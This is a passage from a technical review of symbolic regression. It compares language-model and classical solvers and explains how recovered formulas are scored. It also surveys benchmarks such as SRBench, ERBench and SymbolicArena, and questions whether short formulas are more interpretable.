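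Even so, recovering 81 formulas from unnamed columns is a strong result. It is more than twice the best score when the benchmark was published, and systems then had the column names. With the same language model, SRHarness solved 58 more problems than Codex, and Codex solved 53 more when given a stronger model. The harness and the model mattered about equally here, so a comparison between two systems means little unless both use the same model.

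The group also removed parts of SRHarness to measure what each contributed. Leaving the agent with only a tool for running code cut its recovery on the unnamed problems from 79.28% to 67.57%. In other tests, showing the agent only the single best formula cut recovery from 74.47% to 66.67%. The complete system scored 73%, 74% and 79% on what the article presents as the same problem set, a six-point spread that is nearly as large as some of the effects the tests were meant to detect.

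With a newer DeepSeek model, SRHarness predicted accurately on 95.5% of LSR-Synth problems inside the training range and 92.4% outside it. On this set, accurate predictions have been much easier to get than correct formulas.

### Cost and reproducibility

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, timed several systems on the 129 LSR-Synth problems. Their own system, HarnessSR, is unrelated to SRHarness. The three systems with a language model used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

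| Method | Within 1% | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 32.8% | 0.2 |
| LLM-SR | 34.1% | 31 |
| SR-Scientist | 46.5% | 65 |
| HarnessSR | 65.4% | 3.7 |

LLM-SR took about 150 times as long as PySR and did hardly any better, and with two other language models it did slightly worse. SR-Scientist's gain was larger, and Xia and colleagues estimate that it costs 25 cents per problem with GPT-OSS-120B. An hour per problem is acceptable to a scientist with one dataset, but PySR could also use that time, and this comparison did not test it with an hour per problem.

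HarnessSR uses language-model agents to plan searches, diagnose failures and repair the plans. It needs only 23 model calls per problem, but Li and colleagues first used 4,728 complete runs to tune the prompts and the order of the steps. The untuned version scored 5.4%, far below PySR on its own, so letting a language model direct a search can also make it worse. Li and colleagues tuned the system on the practice problems that Xia and colleagues released, which were built by the same method as LSR-Synth. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this type of problem, and HarnessSR's lead could shrink on others.

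Many of the published comparisons are also uneven. In Xia and colleagues' tests, LaSR came within 1% on 12 to 16% of problems, about half of PySR's score. But they ran PySR for 125 iterations with 15 populations and LaSR for 25 iterations with 10 populations of the same size. PySR therefore did 7.5 times as much evolution, so the results don't show whether LaSR's concept library helped or hurt.

LLM-SR may also have been handicapped by its output limit. *AgenticEvolve* notes that its released code cuts off every reply at 1,024 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may run out of room before it gives its formula. SR-Scientist's limit was 8,192. Xia and colleagues ran LLM-SR with its default settings, and GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, scored lower than Qwen3-Coder-480B in LLM-SR but higher in SR-Scientist. If the cap was in force, it accounts for some of SR-Scientist's 35-point lead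 with GPT-OSS-120B. *AgenticEvolve* replaced this part of both programs and gave them the same evaluator before comparing them.

Even a program without a language model can score very differently from one paper to the next. On the 25 materials problems, PySR came within 1% on 53% in Xia and colleagues' tests and on 75% in Li and colleagues'. Some papers copy earlier scores to avoid new runs. *L2G-SR* took its figures for five earlier methods from the paper on one of them, Deliberate Evolution. The code for Deliberate Evolution was not public when Zhao and colleagues wanted to test it. LLM-SRBench was released without the individual predictions of the systems it tested on LSR-Transform, so Zhang and colleagues could not check whether the six problems they chose for AutoSR were ones that earlier systems had failed.

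## How a recovered formula is scored

Papers on symbolic regression often disagree because they measure success in different ways. Suppose the true formula is sin x, the data come from between −1 and 1, and a program returns x − x³/6, the first two terms of the Taylor series for sin x. At x = 1, the program's formula gives 0.833 and the true value is 0.841, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5 and the true value is 0.14. Some measures give this formula an almost perfect score, and others give it zero.

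### Fit and accuracy thresholds

Between −1 and 1, the NMSE of x − x³/6 is 0.000022, so its R² is 0.99998. Benchmarks often report the share of problems on which R² exceeds 0.999, which means a typical error below about 3% of the target's standard deviation. x − x³/6 passes easily, but the sine is so nearly straight on this interval that even the line 0.904·x has an R² of 0.998.

R² is popular partly because it can be computed without knowing the true formula, so it also works on real measurements. But it hardly penalises a formula for using variables that don't belong. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) added one to three columns of random numbers to each of 120 physics datasets. About 45% of the formulas from deep symbolic regression with an R² above 0.999 used at least one of these columns, as did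 every such formula from E2E, the pretrained transformer.

The formula x − x³/6 also passes the 1% test from the language-model comparisons, which ignores the worst 5% of predictions, because its largest relative error is 0.97%. But sin x + 0.001 fails, although it is never wrong by more than 0.001 and x − x³/6 is wrong by 0.008 at the ends of the interval. The sine is so small near x = 0 that an error of 0.001 is more than 1% of it on a tenth of the interval.

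A continuous score can separate a good approximation from an exact formula. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts the logarithm of the NMSE into a score that runs from 0, for an NMSE of 100 or more, to 1, for 10⁻¹² or less. The formula x − x³/6 scores 0.48, and always predicting the average scores 0.14.

### Error outside the training range

An out-of-distribution test exposes x − x³/6, but only if it reaches far enough:

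| Test interval | R² of x − x³/6 |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (training range) | 0.99998 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.9993 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.991 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 3 | −5.2 |

The formula still scores above the 0.999 threshold on an interval 1.5 times as wide. The last two rows have errors of the same size, but the sine varies much less between 1 and 3 than between −3 and 3, and dividing by that smaller variance makes the score far worse. A score outside the training range therefore means little unless the test range is given.

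Biggio and colleagues made accuracy outside the training range their main measure, and *ERBench* gives an example of why this matters. It fits a polynomial and a PySR formula to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling. The polynomial fits those minutes well but predicts that the object will later become colder than the room. PySR's formula extrapolates much better.

Distant test points don't always help. At x = 100, x² and x² + log x differ by less than 0.05%, so a little noise hides the difference, though the logarithm may be scientifically important. A good test has to cover the region where the competing formulas differ by more than the noise, and for a new phenomenon nobody knows in advance where that is.

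### Symbolic recovery

Symbolic recovery measures whether the program found the true formula. *ERBench* counts a formula f̂ as a recovery of f if either f − f̂ or f/f̂ is a constant. If f is sin x, the approximation x − x³/6 scores zero because neither the difference nor the ratio is constant. Both sin x + 5 and 5·sin x count as recoveries, but 5·sin x + 5 doesn't, because it differs from sin x by both a factor and an added constant.

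Other papers define recovery differently. *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) requires every constant to match. *AgenticEvolve* lets all constants except integer exponents differ from the true values, but requires the error at every training point to be below a thousandth of the target's standard deviation. It puts formulas that contain the true one plus negligible terms in a separate category.

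| Formula | R², −1 to 1 | *ERBench* | Every constant must match | *AgenticEvolve* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x + 5 | −91 | recovered | no | no |
| 5·sin x + 5 | −107 | no | no | no |
| sin(1.0005·x) | over 0.999999 | no | no | exact |
| sin x + 0.00001·x | over 0.999999 | no | no | negligible extra term |
| x − x³/6 | 0.99998 | no | no | no |

The *ERBench* rule accepts a formula that fits very badly and rejects two that are nearly perfect. The first problem is rare in practice, because a program that fits its constants wouldn't return sin x + 5. The second is serious when the data are noisy, because noise shifts every fitted constant a little. *Discovering physical laws with parallel symbolic enumeration* (2024) therefore trims constants to two decimal places before the comparison. For noisy data from chaotic systems, it requires only the right structure and allows an added constant.

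A cut-off on the size of a constant can also cause errors. Matsubara and colleagues note that the code of SRBench, which accepts the same differences as *ERBench*, ignores terms with coefficients below 0.0001. This would usefully remove the extra term from sin x + 0.00001·x, but it would also delete the whole formula for the energy density of an electric field E in a vacuum, which is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹²·E² in standard units.

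No algorithm can decide, for every pair of formulas, whether the two are equal, as Daniel Richardson proved in 1968. Most benchmarks use SymPy, a free computer algebra library, to simplify the difference or ratio of the two formulas until it becomes a constant or time runs out. If a program returns 2·sin(x/2)·cos(x/2), which equals sin x exactly, SymPy has to apply the right identity to confirm the match. *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes* (2024) warns that SymPy's standard simplifier misjudges many complicated but correct answers, and puts formulas through extra rounds of simplification before comparing them. Rounded constants cause another problem. For example, cos(x − 1.5708) differs from sin x by less than 0.000004, because 1.5708 is π/2 rounded, but the two are not algebraically equal.

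*ERBench* also compares formulas numerically, at 1,000 random points between −100 and 100. According to the paper, computer algebra can miss a correct formula but never accepts a wrong one. The numerical check errs the other way and can accept a wrong formula, such as sin x plus a spike too narrow for any of the points to hit. The two checks gave the same recovery rates in its analysis, so *ERBench* kept the numerical one, which is several orders of magnitude faster.

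*Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* suggests comparing how formulas behave, for example as the inputs become very large, since this doesn't depend on their written form. The sine stays between −1 and 1, while x − x³/6 falls without limit as x grows.

### Edit distance between expression trees

A formula with one wrong term scores the same on recovery as one that is wrong everywhere. Matsubara and colleagues proposed the normalised edit distance, which gives partial credit. It is based on the smallest number of single-node insertions, deletions and renamings that turn one expression tree into the other. They divide this number by the number of nodes in the true tree and cap the result at 1. A score of 0 is a perfect match. Before counting, they simplify both formulas with SymPy and replace every constant with the same symbol, so the values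 of constants don't affect the score.

The tree for sin x has two nodes, the sine and x. The tree for x − x³/6 has seven in SymPy's form: a plus sign, x, a multiplication sign, a constant, a power sign, another x and the exponent 3. The way to turn the second tree into the first with the fewest changes is to rename the plus sign as a sine, keep the x directly below it and delete the other five nodes. Dividing these six changes by the two nodes in the tree for sin x gives 3, which is capped at 1, the worst possible score.

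*ERBench* divides by the total number of nodes in both trees, which gives 6/9, or 0.67. It also reports the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct subexpressions the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. A higher Jaccard index is better.

| Formula | R², −1 to 1 | Changes needed | Distance, Matsubara and colleagues | Distance, *ERBench* | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
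| cos x | −2.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| x | 0.987 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| x − x³/6 | 0.99998 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

All three structural measures rank the approximation last, behind cos x, which is wrong almost everywhere. They also favour short answers, since a long wrong formula needs more changes than a short wrong one. On 1,000 hidden formulas in *ERBench*, ordinary linear regression recovered none, but its answers needed only 14.6 changes on average to reach the true formula. PySR recovered 29%, and its answers needed 13.4 changes on average. Answers from the other four symbolic regression programs needed more changes than those from linear regression.

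Edit distance is still useful when recovery rates are too low to tell programs apart. On the hardest physics problems with random columns added, seven of the eight programs that Matsubara and colleagues tested recovered no formulas, but their average edit distances ranged from 0.82 to 1.

To test whether edit distance agrees with human judgment, researchers asked 23 volunteers to compare a program's formula with the true one on 24 problems and rate it from 1 (completely different) to 5 (equivalent). The volunteers had doctorates or were studying for one, in fields from mathematics to medical nutrition. The correlation between edit distance and the ratings was −0.416, which is negative because a smaller distance means a closer match. R² had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.005).

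The study supports edit distance over R² as a measure of resemblance, but a correlation of −0.416 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings. The volunteers saw the true formula and rated how close the other came to it, a task much nearer to what edit distance measures than to what R² measures. Matsubara and colleagues chose problems on which the formula with the best R² differed from the one with the smallest edit distance. Most of the formulas probably fitted well, so R² may have varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The result doesn't show which formula a scientist would find more useful for making predictions.

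### Complexity relative to the true formula

Many papers report a formula's complexity next to its accuracy, but some programs measure complexity by counting operators and others by counting nodes. In SRBench, each program may supply its own count, so *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counted the nodes of every formula after simplifying it with SymPy. Simplifying first matters because 2·sin(x/2)·cos(x/2) has 11 nodes as written and two once SymPy reduces it to sin x.

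When the true formula is known, a recovered formula's length can be judged against it. *SymbolicArena* divides the number of nodes in the true formula by the number in the recovered one and caps the result at 1. For example, if the true formula is sin x, which has two nodes, x − x³/6 scores 2/7, or 0.29, because it has seven. But x and even a plain constant score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy or recovery. A later section covers whether shorter formulas are also easier to understand.

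### Language models as judges

Since 2025, several benchmarks have used a language model to judge whether two formulas are equivalent, as LLM-SRBench did with GPT-4o. *LLM-ACES* (2026), which tests systems that look for differential equations, explains that edit distance penalises a correct formula if it is written differently. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites both formulas in a standard form, replaces every coefficient with the same symbol, keeps the exponents, and compares the terms. It agreed with a manual review on 98.4% of the comparisons checked. By this procedure x − x³/6 does not match sin x, but sin(3x) would, although its R² on the original interval is only 0.44.

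Xia and colleagues, who developed SR-Scientist, had GPT-OSS-120B judge each formula ten times and sent every split vote to people. In a trial on 121 cases, the model's unanimous votes matched people's judgments 98.3% of the time.

High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every answer is wrong. SR-Scientist found the true equation for about nine of 129 problems, so a judge that always answered "not equivalent" would be right 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two judges agree on a share p of cases, and chance alone would produce agreement on a share e, then

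κ = (p − e)/(1 − e).

Agreement on 95% of cases gives a kappa of 0.9 if chance would produce 50%, but only 0.5 if chance would produce 90%.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used kappa to check the judge in its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench. In one part of the benchmark, the hidden formula is a published law with new terms added. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares the answer with this formula, running small numerical tests if needed, and gives one of five scores. A score of 0 means the answer is unrelated, 0.25 means it has the right variables or trend, 0.5 means it matches the published law, 0.75 means it also includes most of the new terms, and 1 means it is the complete formula. As an answer for sin x, x − x³/6 would presumably get 0.25.

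Five researchers with scientific training independently scored 135 answers without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model had written each answer. Huang and colleagues compared their majority score with the judge's, using a form of kappa that counts a disagreement of two levels four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. Kappa was 0.84 for this comparison and ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

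The scores matched exactly on only 66.7% of the answers, though 98.5% were within one level. The judge is therefore more reliable for average scores than for counting complete recoveries, because one level separates 0.75 from 1. The 135 answers were spread evenly over the judge's score levels, so agreement on a typical batch may differ.

A judge may also apply a stricter or looser standard than readers expect. *SymbolicArena* uses Claude Opus 5 as its judge. On one problem the true formula was sin x₁ + sin(x₂²), and PySR returned the same formula plus 0.0000000117. The judge labeled the two "not equivalent", and the answer scored 0.49 out of 1 for symbolic quality. The label is literally correct, but *ERBench* would have counted the formula as recovered. Recovery rates from papers with different judges or instructions are therefore not directly comparable.

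Judges can also contradict themselves. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared the formulas that each program found in three runs of the same problem, they found inconsistent verdicts in 8 of 2,250 cases. They saved the verdicts so that others could check them. *AgenticEvolve* avoids the problem by applying its rules to all 60 of its runs with one script, which gives the same answer every time. But someone must first decide which constants are free and how small a term must be to count as negligible.

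## Benchmarks for symbolic regression and what they have found

For many years, people who wrote symbolic regression programs tested them mostly on short formulas that other researchers had made up for the purpose. Four of these sets are still in use:

| Set | Problems | One of its formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Keijzer (2003) | 15 | 0.3·x·sin(2πx) |
| Vladislavleva (2009) | 8 | e^(−(x − 1)²) / (1.2 + (y − 2.5)²) |
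| Korns (2011) | 15 | 2 − 2.1·cos(9.8x)·sin(1.3w) |
| Nguyen (2011) | 12 | sin x + sin y² |

Keijzer wanted to test linear scaling and extrapolation, and Ekaterina Vladislavleva and colleagues were interested in both the size and accuracy of formulas. Michael Korns gave each program five inputs, though only two matter in the example. The Nguyen problems come from Nguyen Quang Uy and colleagues, who needed simple test cases for a new kind of crossover. Matsubara and colleagues describe the original ten as having one or two inputs and 20 to 100 random data points each.

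These sets became too easy to distinguish good programs from very good ones. By 2021, even genetic programming without a neural network recovered nearly nine in ten of the Nguyen problems. The formulas are also well known, so a developer can adjust a program until it finds them, and they probably appear in language models' training data.

Researchers had long complained about this. *ERBench* credits McDermott and colleagues with first raising the problem in 2012, when they collected formulas from the literature but left the testing to others. Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018), in *Where are we now?*, objected that authors chose which methods to compare against and left reviewers to judge whether the comparison was fair. They ran four symbolic regression programs and ten established machine-learning methods on 94 real-world datasets. This was the first version of SRBench, now the best-known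 benchmark in the field.

### SRBench

La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, enlarged the comparison to 252 datasets, 14 symbolic regression programs and seven ordinary machine-learning methods, including random forests and neural networks. They published all the code and results so others could add programs.

Ten of the 14 programs used genetic programming, ranging from gplearn, a plain version of Koza's algorithm, to Operon. The other four were AI Feynman, deep symbolic regression, a Bayesian program, and FFX, which generates many simple terms and combines them by regression. La Cava and colleagues left out Eureqa because its code is closed and nobody outside the company can control how much computation it uses. Instead, they tested AFP and AFP-FE, two open programs built on algorithms that Eureqa's creators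 had published.

Of the 252 datasets, 130 have known formulas. Most of these are AI Feynman's physics equations, without the three that contain an arcsine or arccosine, which most of the programs didn't support. The other 14 come from Steven Strogatz's textbook on dynamics. For these, the program is given the current state of a system and has to find the formula for its rate of change. For example, if two competing species have populations x and y, the formula for the growth rate of x is 3x − 2xy − x².

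The remaining 122 are unknown-formula problems, on which a program can be judged only by the accuracy and size of its formulas.

| | Unknown-formula problems | Known-formula problems |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 122 | 130 |
| Methods | 14 symbolic, 7 ordinary | 14 symbolic |
| Runs per dataset | 10 | 10 at each noise level |
| Noise added to the target | none | 0, 0.1%, 1% or 10% |
| Limit per run | 500,000 evaluations or 48 hours | 1 million evaluations or 8 hours |

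The noise percentages are relative to the target's root mean square, a measure of its typical size. Each run had one processor core, and the limits allowed about 1.7 million core-hours in total.

On the problems with unknown formulas, the most accurate symbolic programs combined genetic programming with constant fitting, a search that uses a formula's intermediate values, or both. These included Operon; FEAT, which adds up evolved terms; and SBP-GP, which calculates the value a branch of the formula tree must produce for the whole formula to be correct.

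Many of the 122 datasets behind this ranking are artificial and come from a single generator of formulas by the statistician Jerome Friedman. La Cava and colleagues analysed these separately and found that the top methods differed more on them than on the other datasets. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth curves, did poorly on Friedman's data and very well on the rest. On one group of real datasets where straight-line models also did well, Operon's results were mediocre, while gplearn and deep symbolic regression did well. The overall ranking did not change much, but Operon may not be the best choice for a small, nearly linear dataset.

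The programs ranked differently on symbolic recovery. AI Feynman was the best at recovering the Feynman formulas, and the next four were deep symbolic regression, AFP-FE, AFP and gplearn. None of these five was among the most accurate on the unknown-formula problems. Operon also predicted the known-formula problems well, but few of its formulas were equivalent to the true ones. Programs that force every formula into a fixed form, such as a sum of evolved terms, also did badly at recovery, because most of the true formulas don't have that form.

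Tests by AI Feynman's developers had shown that its method depends on clean data. When La Cava and colleagues added noise, the deep-learning and genetic programming approaches recovered formulas about equally well.

Deep symbolic regression was at the simple end of the Pareto front on problems whose formulas were unknown, but each program reported its own complexity count, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

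### What was wrong with the Feynman data

Matsubara and colleagues found serious flaws in the data for the Feynman equations, which are the core of SRBench. Udrescu and Tegmark had drawn most values at random from between 1 and 5, whatever the variable stood for. Even the speed of light, a constant, varies between 1 and 5 in the data.

This made many of the problems identical. The force of friction is μ·N, where μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the force pressing the surfaces together. The force on an electric charge is q·E, where q is the charge and E is the electric field. Without the names, the program's task in both problems is to find that one column is the product of two others, each with values between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the problems had at least one such duplicate, so a program that solved one of them got credit more than once.

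Narrow ranges can also make two different laws look the same. Suppose someone on a platform measures an event at position x and time t, and a passenger travels past at speed u. In Newtonian physics, the passenger measures the position as x − u·t, which is the Galilean transformation. In Einstein's, the answer is the Lorentz transformation,

(x − u·t) / √(1 − u²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, the two differ by only 0.5%, and at the speed of a car they differ by less than one part in 10 trillion. A dataset has to include very high speeds before any program can tell which law produced it.

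The original data also contained physical errors. Some variables that must be whole numbers took fractional values, and some that can be negative were always positive. Finally, the data included only variables that mattered. Someone who didn't know the law of friction might also record the contact area and the object's speed, and would need the program to ignore both.

Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt all 120 datasets. They fixed the physical constants at their true values and gave each variable a range typical of experiments, in standard units. The range usually spans a factor of 100; the coefficient of friction, for example, now runs from 0.01 to 1. They classed 30 problems as easy, 40 as medium and 50 as hard, based on the number of operations and the width of the ranges. They also made a copy of each dataset with one to three extra columns of random numbers, bringing the total to 240.

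They then tested the five programs that had been best at recovery in SRBench, along with three newer ones. Each program had up to 24 hours per problem and could try up to 100 settings. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 120, calculated from the percentages they report. "Accurate" means an R² above 0.999.

| Program | Accurate | Recovered | Accurate, with random columns | Recovered, with random columns |
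|---|---|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 70 | 24 | 37 | 6 |
| PySR | 57 | 32 | 11 | 8 |
| Deep symbolic regression | 51 | 19 | 52 | 4 |
| E2E | 22 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| AI Feynman | 15 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| AFP-FE | 11 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| AFP | 9 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| gplearn | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

AI Feynman solved all 100 equations from the Feynman Lectures in its developers' own test, but it recovered 11 of the 120 equations here. PySR recovered the most, 32, though only 2 of those were among the 50 hard problems. When random columns were added to the data, no program recovered more than 8 equations.

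The random columns did not appear to affect deep symbolic regression's accuracy, but many of its accurate formulas used them. About two-thirds of PySR's formulas used a random column, but none with an R² above 0.999 did, so a very good fit was also a sign that PySR had chosen the right variables.

Part of the drop probably comes from the units rather than the difficulty of the laws. If the planets' distances are in metres and their periods in seconds, Kepler's law becomes T = 5.45 × 10⁻¹⁰·a·√a. Deep symbolic regression starts every constant at 1, so it would have to move this one by more than nine orders of magnitude. A scientist would normally rescale the data first. The random columns can also contain values as small as 10⁻³³ or as large as 10³³, a range rarely seen in real measurements. The new datasets are a better test than the old ones of whether a program can handle raw physical data,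 but a careful user could expect somewhat better results than those in the table.

### SRBench in 2025

The original SRBench took a lot of computation to run, and its formulas were public, so developers could tune their programs on them. Its organisers held competitions with new problems in 2022 and 2023. *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) adds expert judgments, which the next section covers.

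Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) then revised the benchmark in *Call for Action*. They nearly doubled the number of methods, and Cava Lab's *SRBench* page now lists 25. But they cut the number of problems from 252 to 24 and focused on the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. No single program was best on every dataset.

Twelve of the 24 problems are scientific laws. One is Hubble's law, which gives the speed at which a galaxy recedes from us as 73.3·D here, where D is its distance. Another is Leavitt's law, −2.084·log P + 15.65, which gives the brightness of a certain type of pulsating star from its period P. Both formulas are straight lines, Leavitt's when plotted against log P. The original discoveries were difficult because the measurements were scattered and nobody knew which quantities to compare.

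Imai Aldeia and colleagues also asked researchers to agree on rules for tuning, time limits and computing resources, and to keep updating the benchmark. Without such rules, a program's score depends heavily on who runs it. PySR, for example, scored 53% and 75% on the same 25 materials problems when different people ran it.

Other researchers have built benchmarks for particular fields. Aldeia describes one by Thing and Koksbang with 28 datasets from cosmology and particle astrophysics. Most of the 12 programs tested on it performed poorly. Another benchmark compares five programs on problems from civil engineering, where people have traditionally derived formulas by linear regression.

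### ERBench: formulas that nobody has seen

Unlike the 2025 SRBench, *ERBench*, published in June 2026, ranks programs by symbolic recovery. It argues that accuracy within the range of the data is a poor guide for scientists, and that to find unknown laws they should trust the program that most reliably finds known ones.

The benchmark has 10,000 public formulas for development and 1,000 others that are kept secret. The public set contains 606 formulas from older benchmarks, including all four sets in the first table. Another 4,091 are new to symbolic regression benchmarks and come mostly from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. The remaining 5,303 are computer-generated random formulas.

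To take the test, a developer downloads data points from the secret formulas, runs a program on them and submits its answers to a website. The website shuffles the problems, rows and columns for every request and reports only overall scores, so a developer can't work out the formulas by submitting many guesses. Running times are not comparable because people run the programs on their own computers.

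In the first test, which used each program's default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas, gplearn recovered 5%, and deep symbolic regression, E2E and Operon recovered none. Deep symbolic regression had recovered 83.6% of the Nguyen problems, so a high score on that set is a poor guide to performance on harder problems.

Operon's zero may partly reflect its default settings, which favor accuracy and do little to keep formulas short. As a result, it often returns a formula that fits almost perfectly but isn't exactly right, as in Moreno Arcas's test on clean data. A user who simplified Operon's formulas or chose a shorter one from its Pareto front might do better.

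The public formulas also allow a developer to vary one condition at a time. *ERBench* reports how PySR's recovery of the Feynman equations changed with several of them:

- **Complexity.** PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13.
- **Noise.** Recovery fell steadily as the noise increased.
- **Number of data points.** Recovery rose steadily with more data. In a separate test on 40 equations, however, PySR recovered 96.5% with only five points per input and 100% with 80, so the effect can be small.
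- **Distribution of the inputs.** Recovery was up to about 10% higher when the points were spread evenly than when they came from a more varied distribution.

Complexity mattered most, as the earlier count of expression trees would suggest.

The range of the inputs also matters, more for some methods than for others. An exhaustive search finds a short formula wherever the points lie, because it tries every candidate, but a search guided by error is more easily misled. One test used 100 points from eˣ − x³ in an interval ten units wide. Shifting the interval changed the recovery rates of two error-guided programs, although the formula and the number of points stayed the same.

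Pretrained transformers had the most trouble with changes in the range of the data. Three of them, including E2E, could recover x² from points like those in their training data. Recovery dropped sharply when the points moved outside that range, even though x² is one of the simplest nonlinear formulas.

*ERBench* is a limited guide to scientific discovery. A computer generated all the secret formulas, and they may not resemble the laws that scientists look for. A program with a prior taken from published equations, like the Bayesian machine scientist, would gain less from that prior here than it might in physics. The data also come without variable names or a description, so the test can't measure whether background knowledge helps. Leaving these out is a reasonable way to rule out memorisation, but a language-model system's score would then be weak evidence of its usefulness to a scientist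 who can describe the problem.

### SymbolicArena: fifty problems in place of 664

Running a slow program on so many benchmarks is impractical. In *SymbolicArena* (September 2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues pooled 664 problems with known formulas and chose 50 that would give nearly the same results as the full pool. The pool includes the four small sets, both versions of SRBench, Matsubara and colleagues' datasets, and LLM-SRBench, the benchmark for language models.

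To choose the 50, they ran each of four programs three times on every problem. They favoured problems where errors differed widely between programs but each program's results were consistent from run to run. They also required a mix of sources and difficulty, and excluded near-duplicates.

They then checked whether the short version agreed with the long one. The four programs' average scores on the 50 problems differed from their scores on all 664 by 0.14, where a difference of 1 means a tenfold change in error. Six other ways of choosing 50 problems, including random choice, gave differences of about 0.5 to 1.0. Nine programs, including three not used in the selection, ranked in almost the same order on both versions. However, any flaws in the full set carry over to the 50 problems, which include some of the original Feynman equations as well as the rebuilt ones.

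Fifteen programs ran three times on each of the 50 problems, with three hours per run. The table shows ten of the programs, with all scores out of 100. Fit is the logarithmic score based on the NMSE, and the noisy scores come from runs with 5% noise added to the training data.

| Program | Fit, inside the training range | Fit, outside it | Symbolic fidelity | Fit inside, 5% noise | Symbolic fidelity, 5% noise |
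|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | 77.91 | 73.35 | 42.15 | 46.69 | 36.43 |
| PySR | 70.34 | 66.28 | 44.60 | 41.05 | 30.66 |
| uDSR | 64.84 | 55.94 | 41.25 | 38.87 | 27.88 |
| FePySR | 59.84 | 55.45 | 48.13 | 41.69 | 36.44 |
| E2E | 57.09 | 42.40 | 29.96 | 36.31 | 27.30 |
| LLM-SR | 42.59 | 32.78 | 35.89 | 33.36 | 31.26 |
| DrSR | 41.86 | 32.82 | 39.51 | 31.76 | 33.36 |
| Operon | 38.89 | 30.64 | 25.06 | 32.97 | 23.60 |
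| Deep Symbolic Optimization | 38.56 | 34.14 | 43.19 | 37.61 | 42.83 |
| gplearn | 31.37 | 24.96 | 28.25 | 29.93 | 27.30 |

On clean data, iMCTS, a Monte Carlo tree search program that also uses mutation and crossover, had the best fit. FePySR, which trains a neural network to find useful combinations of the inputs and passes them to PySR, had the highest symbolic fidelity and the shortest formulas. PySR itself came second on all three measures.

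Symbolic fidelity gives 100 points to a formula that the judge considers equivalent to the true one, and up to 50 to any other formula, depending on how many of the right variables and operators it contains and how similar its tree is. FePySR's score of 48.13 is therefore compatible with many different recovery rates. If its wrong formulas scored 30 on average, it recovered the true formula for about a quarter of the problems. The top five programs on this measure are within seven points of one another, which is a small gap on 50 problems.

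A difference of about 7 points in the fit score corresponds to a tenfold change in the NMSE. Operon's 38.89 corresponds to an NMSE of about 0.0004, which would pass the usual test of an R² above 0.999, and PySR's 70.34 corresponds to about 0.00000001. Operon's fit is very good and PySR's is nearly perfect, so the 31-point gap between them would show only in data with almost no noise. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues added 5% noise, the gap shrank to 8 points.

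Noise also changed which program had the highest symbolic fidelity. FePySR's score dropped from 48.13 to 36.44, while Deep Symbolic Optimization, the software for deep symbolic regression, stayed at about 43 and took first place. Its score probably held steady because its settings included no adjustable constants, which gave it fewer ways to fit the noise. This also meant it could not recover a formula that needed an unusual constant, which helps to explain its poor fit.

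All 15 programs ran with default or recommended settings, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that tuning could change the ranking. The lack of tuning may be one reason why Operon came only tenth for fit here. It was a leader in SRBench, where La Cava and colleagues let each program choose among six settings for every unknown-formula dataset. JAXSR, which is not in the table, ran with only polynomial terms, so it could not find a formula that contains a sine or a ratio. PySR ran as a single process, although it normally evolves its populations in parallel.

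The results are least informative about language models. LLM-SR and DrSR, which adds an analysis of the residuals to the same approach, both used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and could write at most 1,024 tokens per reply. In the SRHarness group's tests, a stronger model more than tripled Codex's count, so LLM-SR and DrSR might score much higher with a current model. None of the 15 programs was an agent such as SR-Scientist.

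## Whether a formula is easier to understand than a black-box model

Researchers usually judge how readable a formula is by counting its parts. *GESR* (2026) counts the nodes of the expression tree and *GENSR* (2026) counts tokens, and both treat a low count as a sign that people can interpret the formula. But a low count only shows that a formula is short, and researchers would have to test people to find out whether they understand it better than a black-box model.

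### Two senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticizes papers that call models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguishes several senses of it. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

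Kepler's law has both properties. Saturn's distance is 9.539, whose square root is a little over 3, so most people could work out in their heads that its period is about 29 years. The parts of the formula also have a meaning. A planet at distance a travels a path a times as long as the Earth's at 1/√a times the Earth's speed, and dividing length by speed gives a·√a. But this explanation comes from the physics of orbits, and nobody could get it from the formula alone.

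The small neural network that could fit the same six planets has 31 adjustable numbers. A person with a calculator could work through it in several minutes, so it is arguably simulatable too. But it isn't decomposable, because none of the 31 numbers stands for anything about planets.

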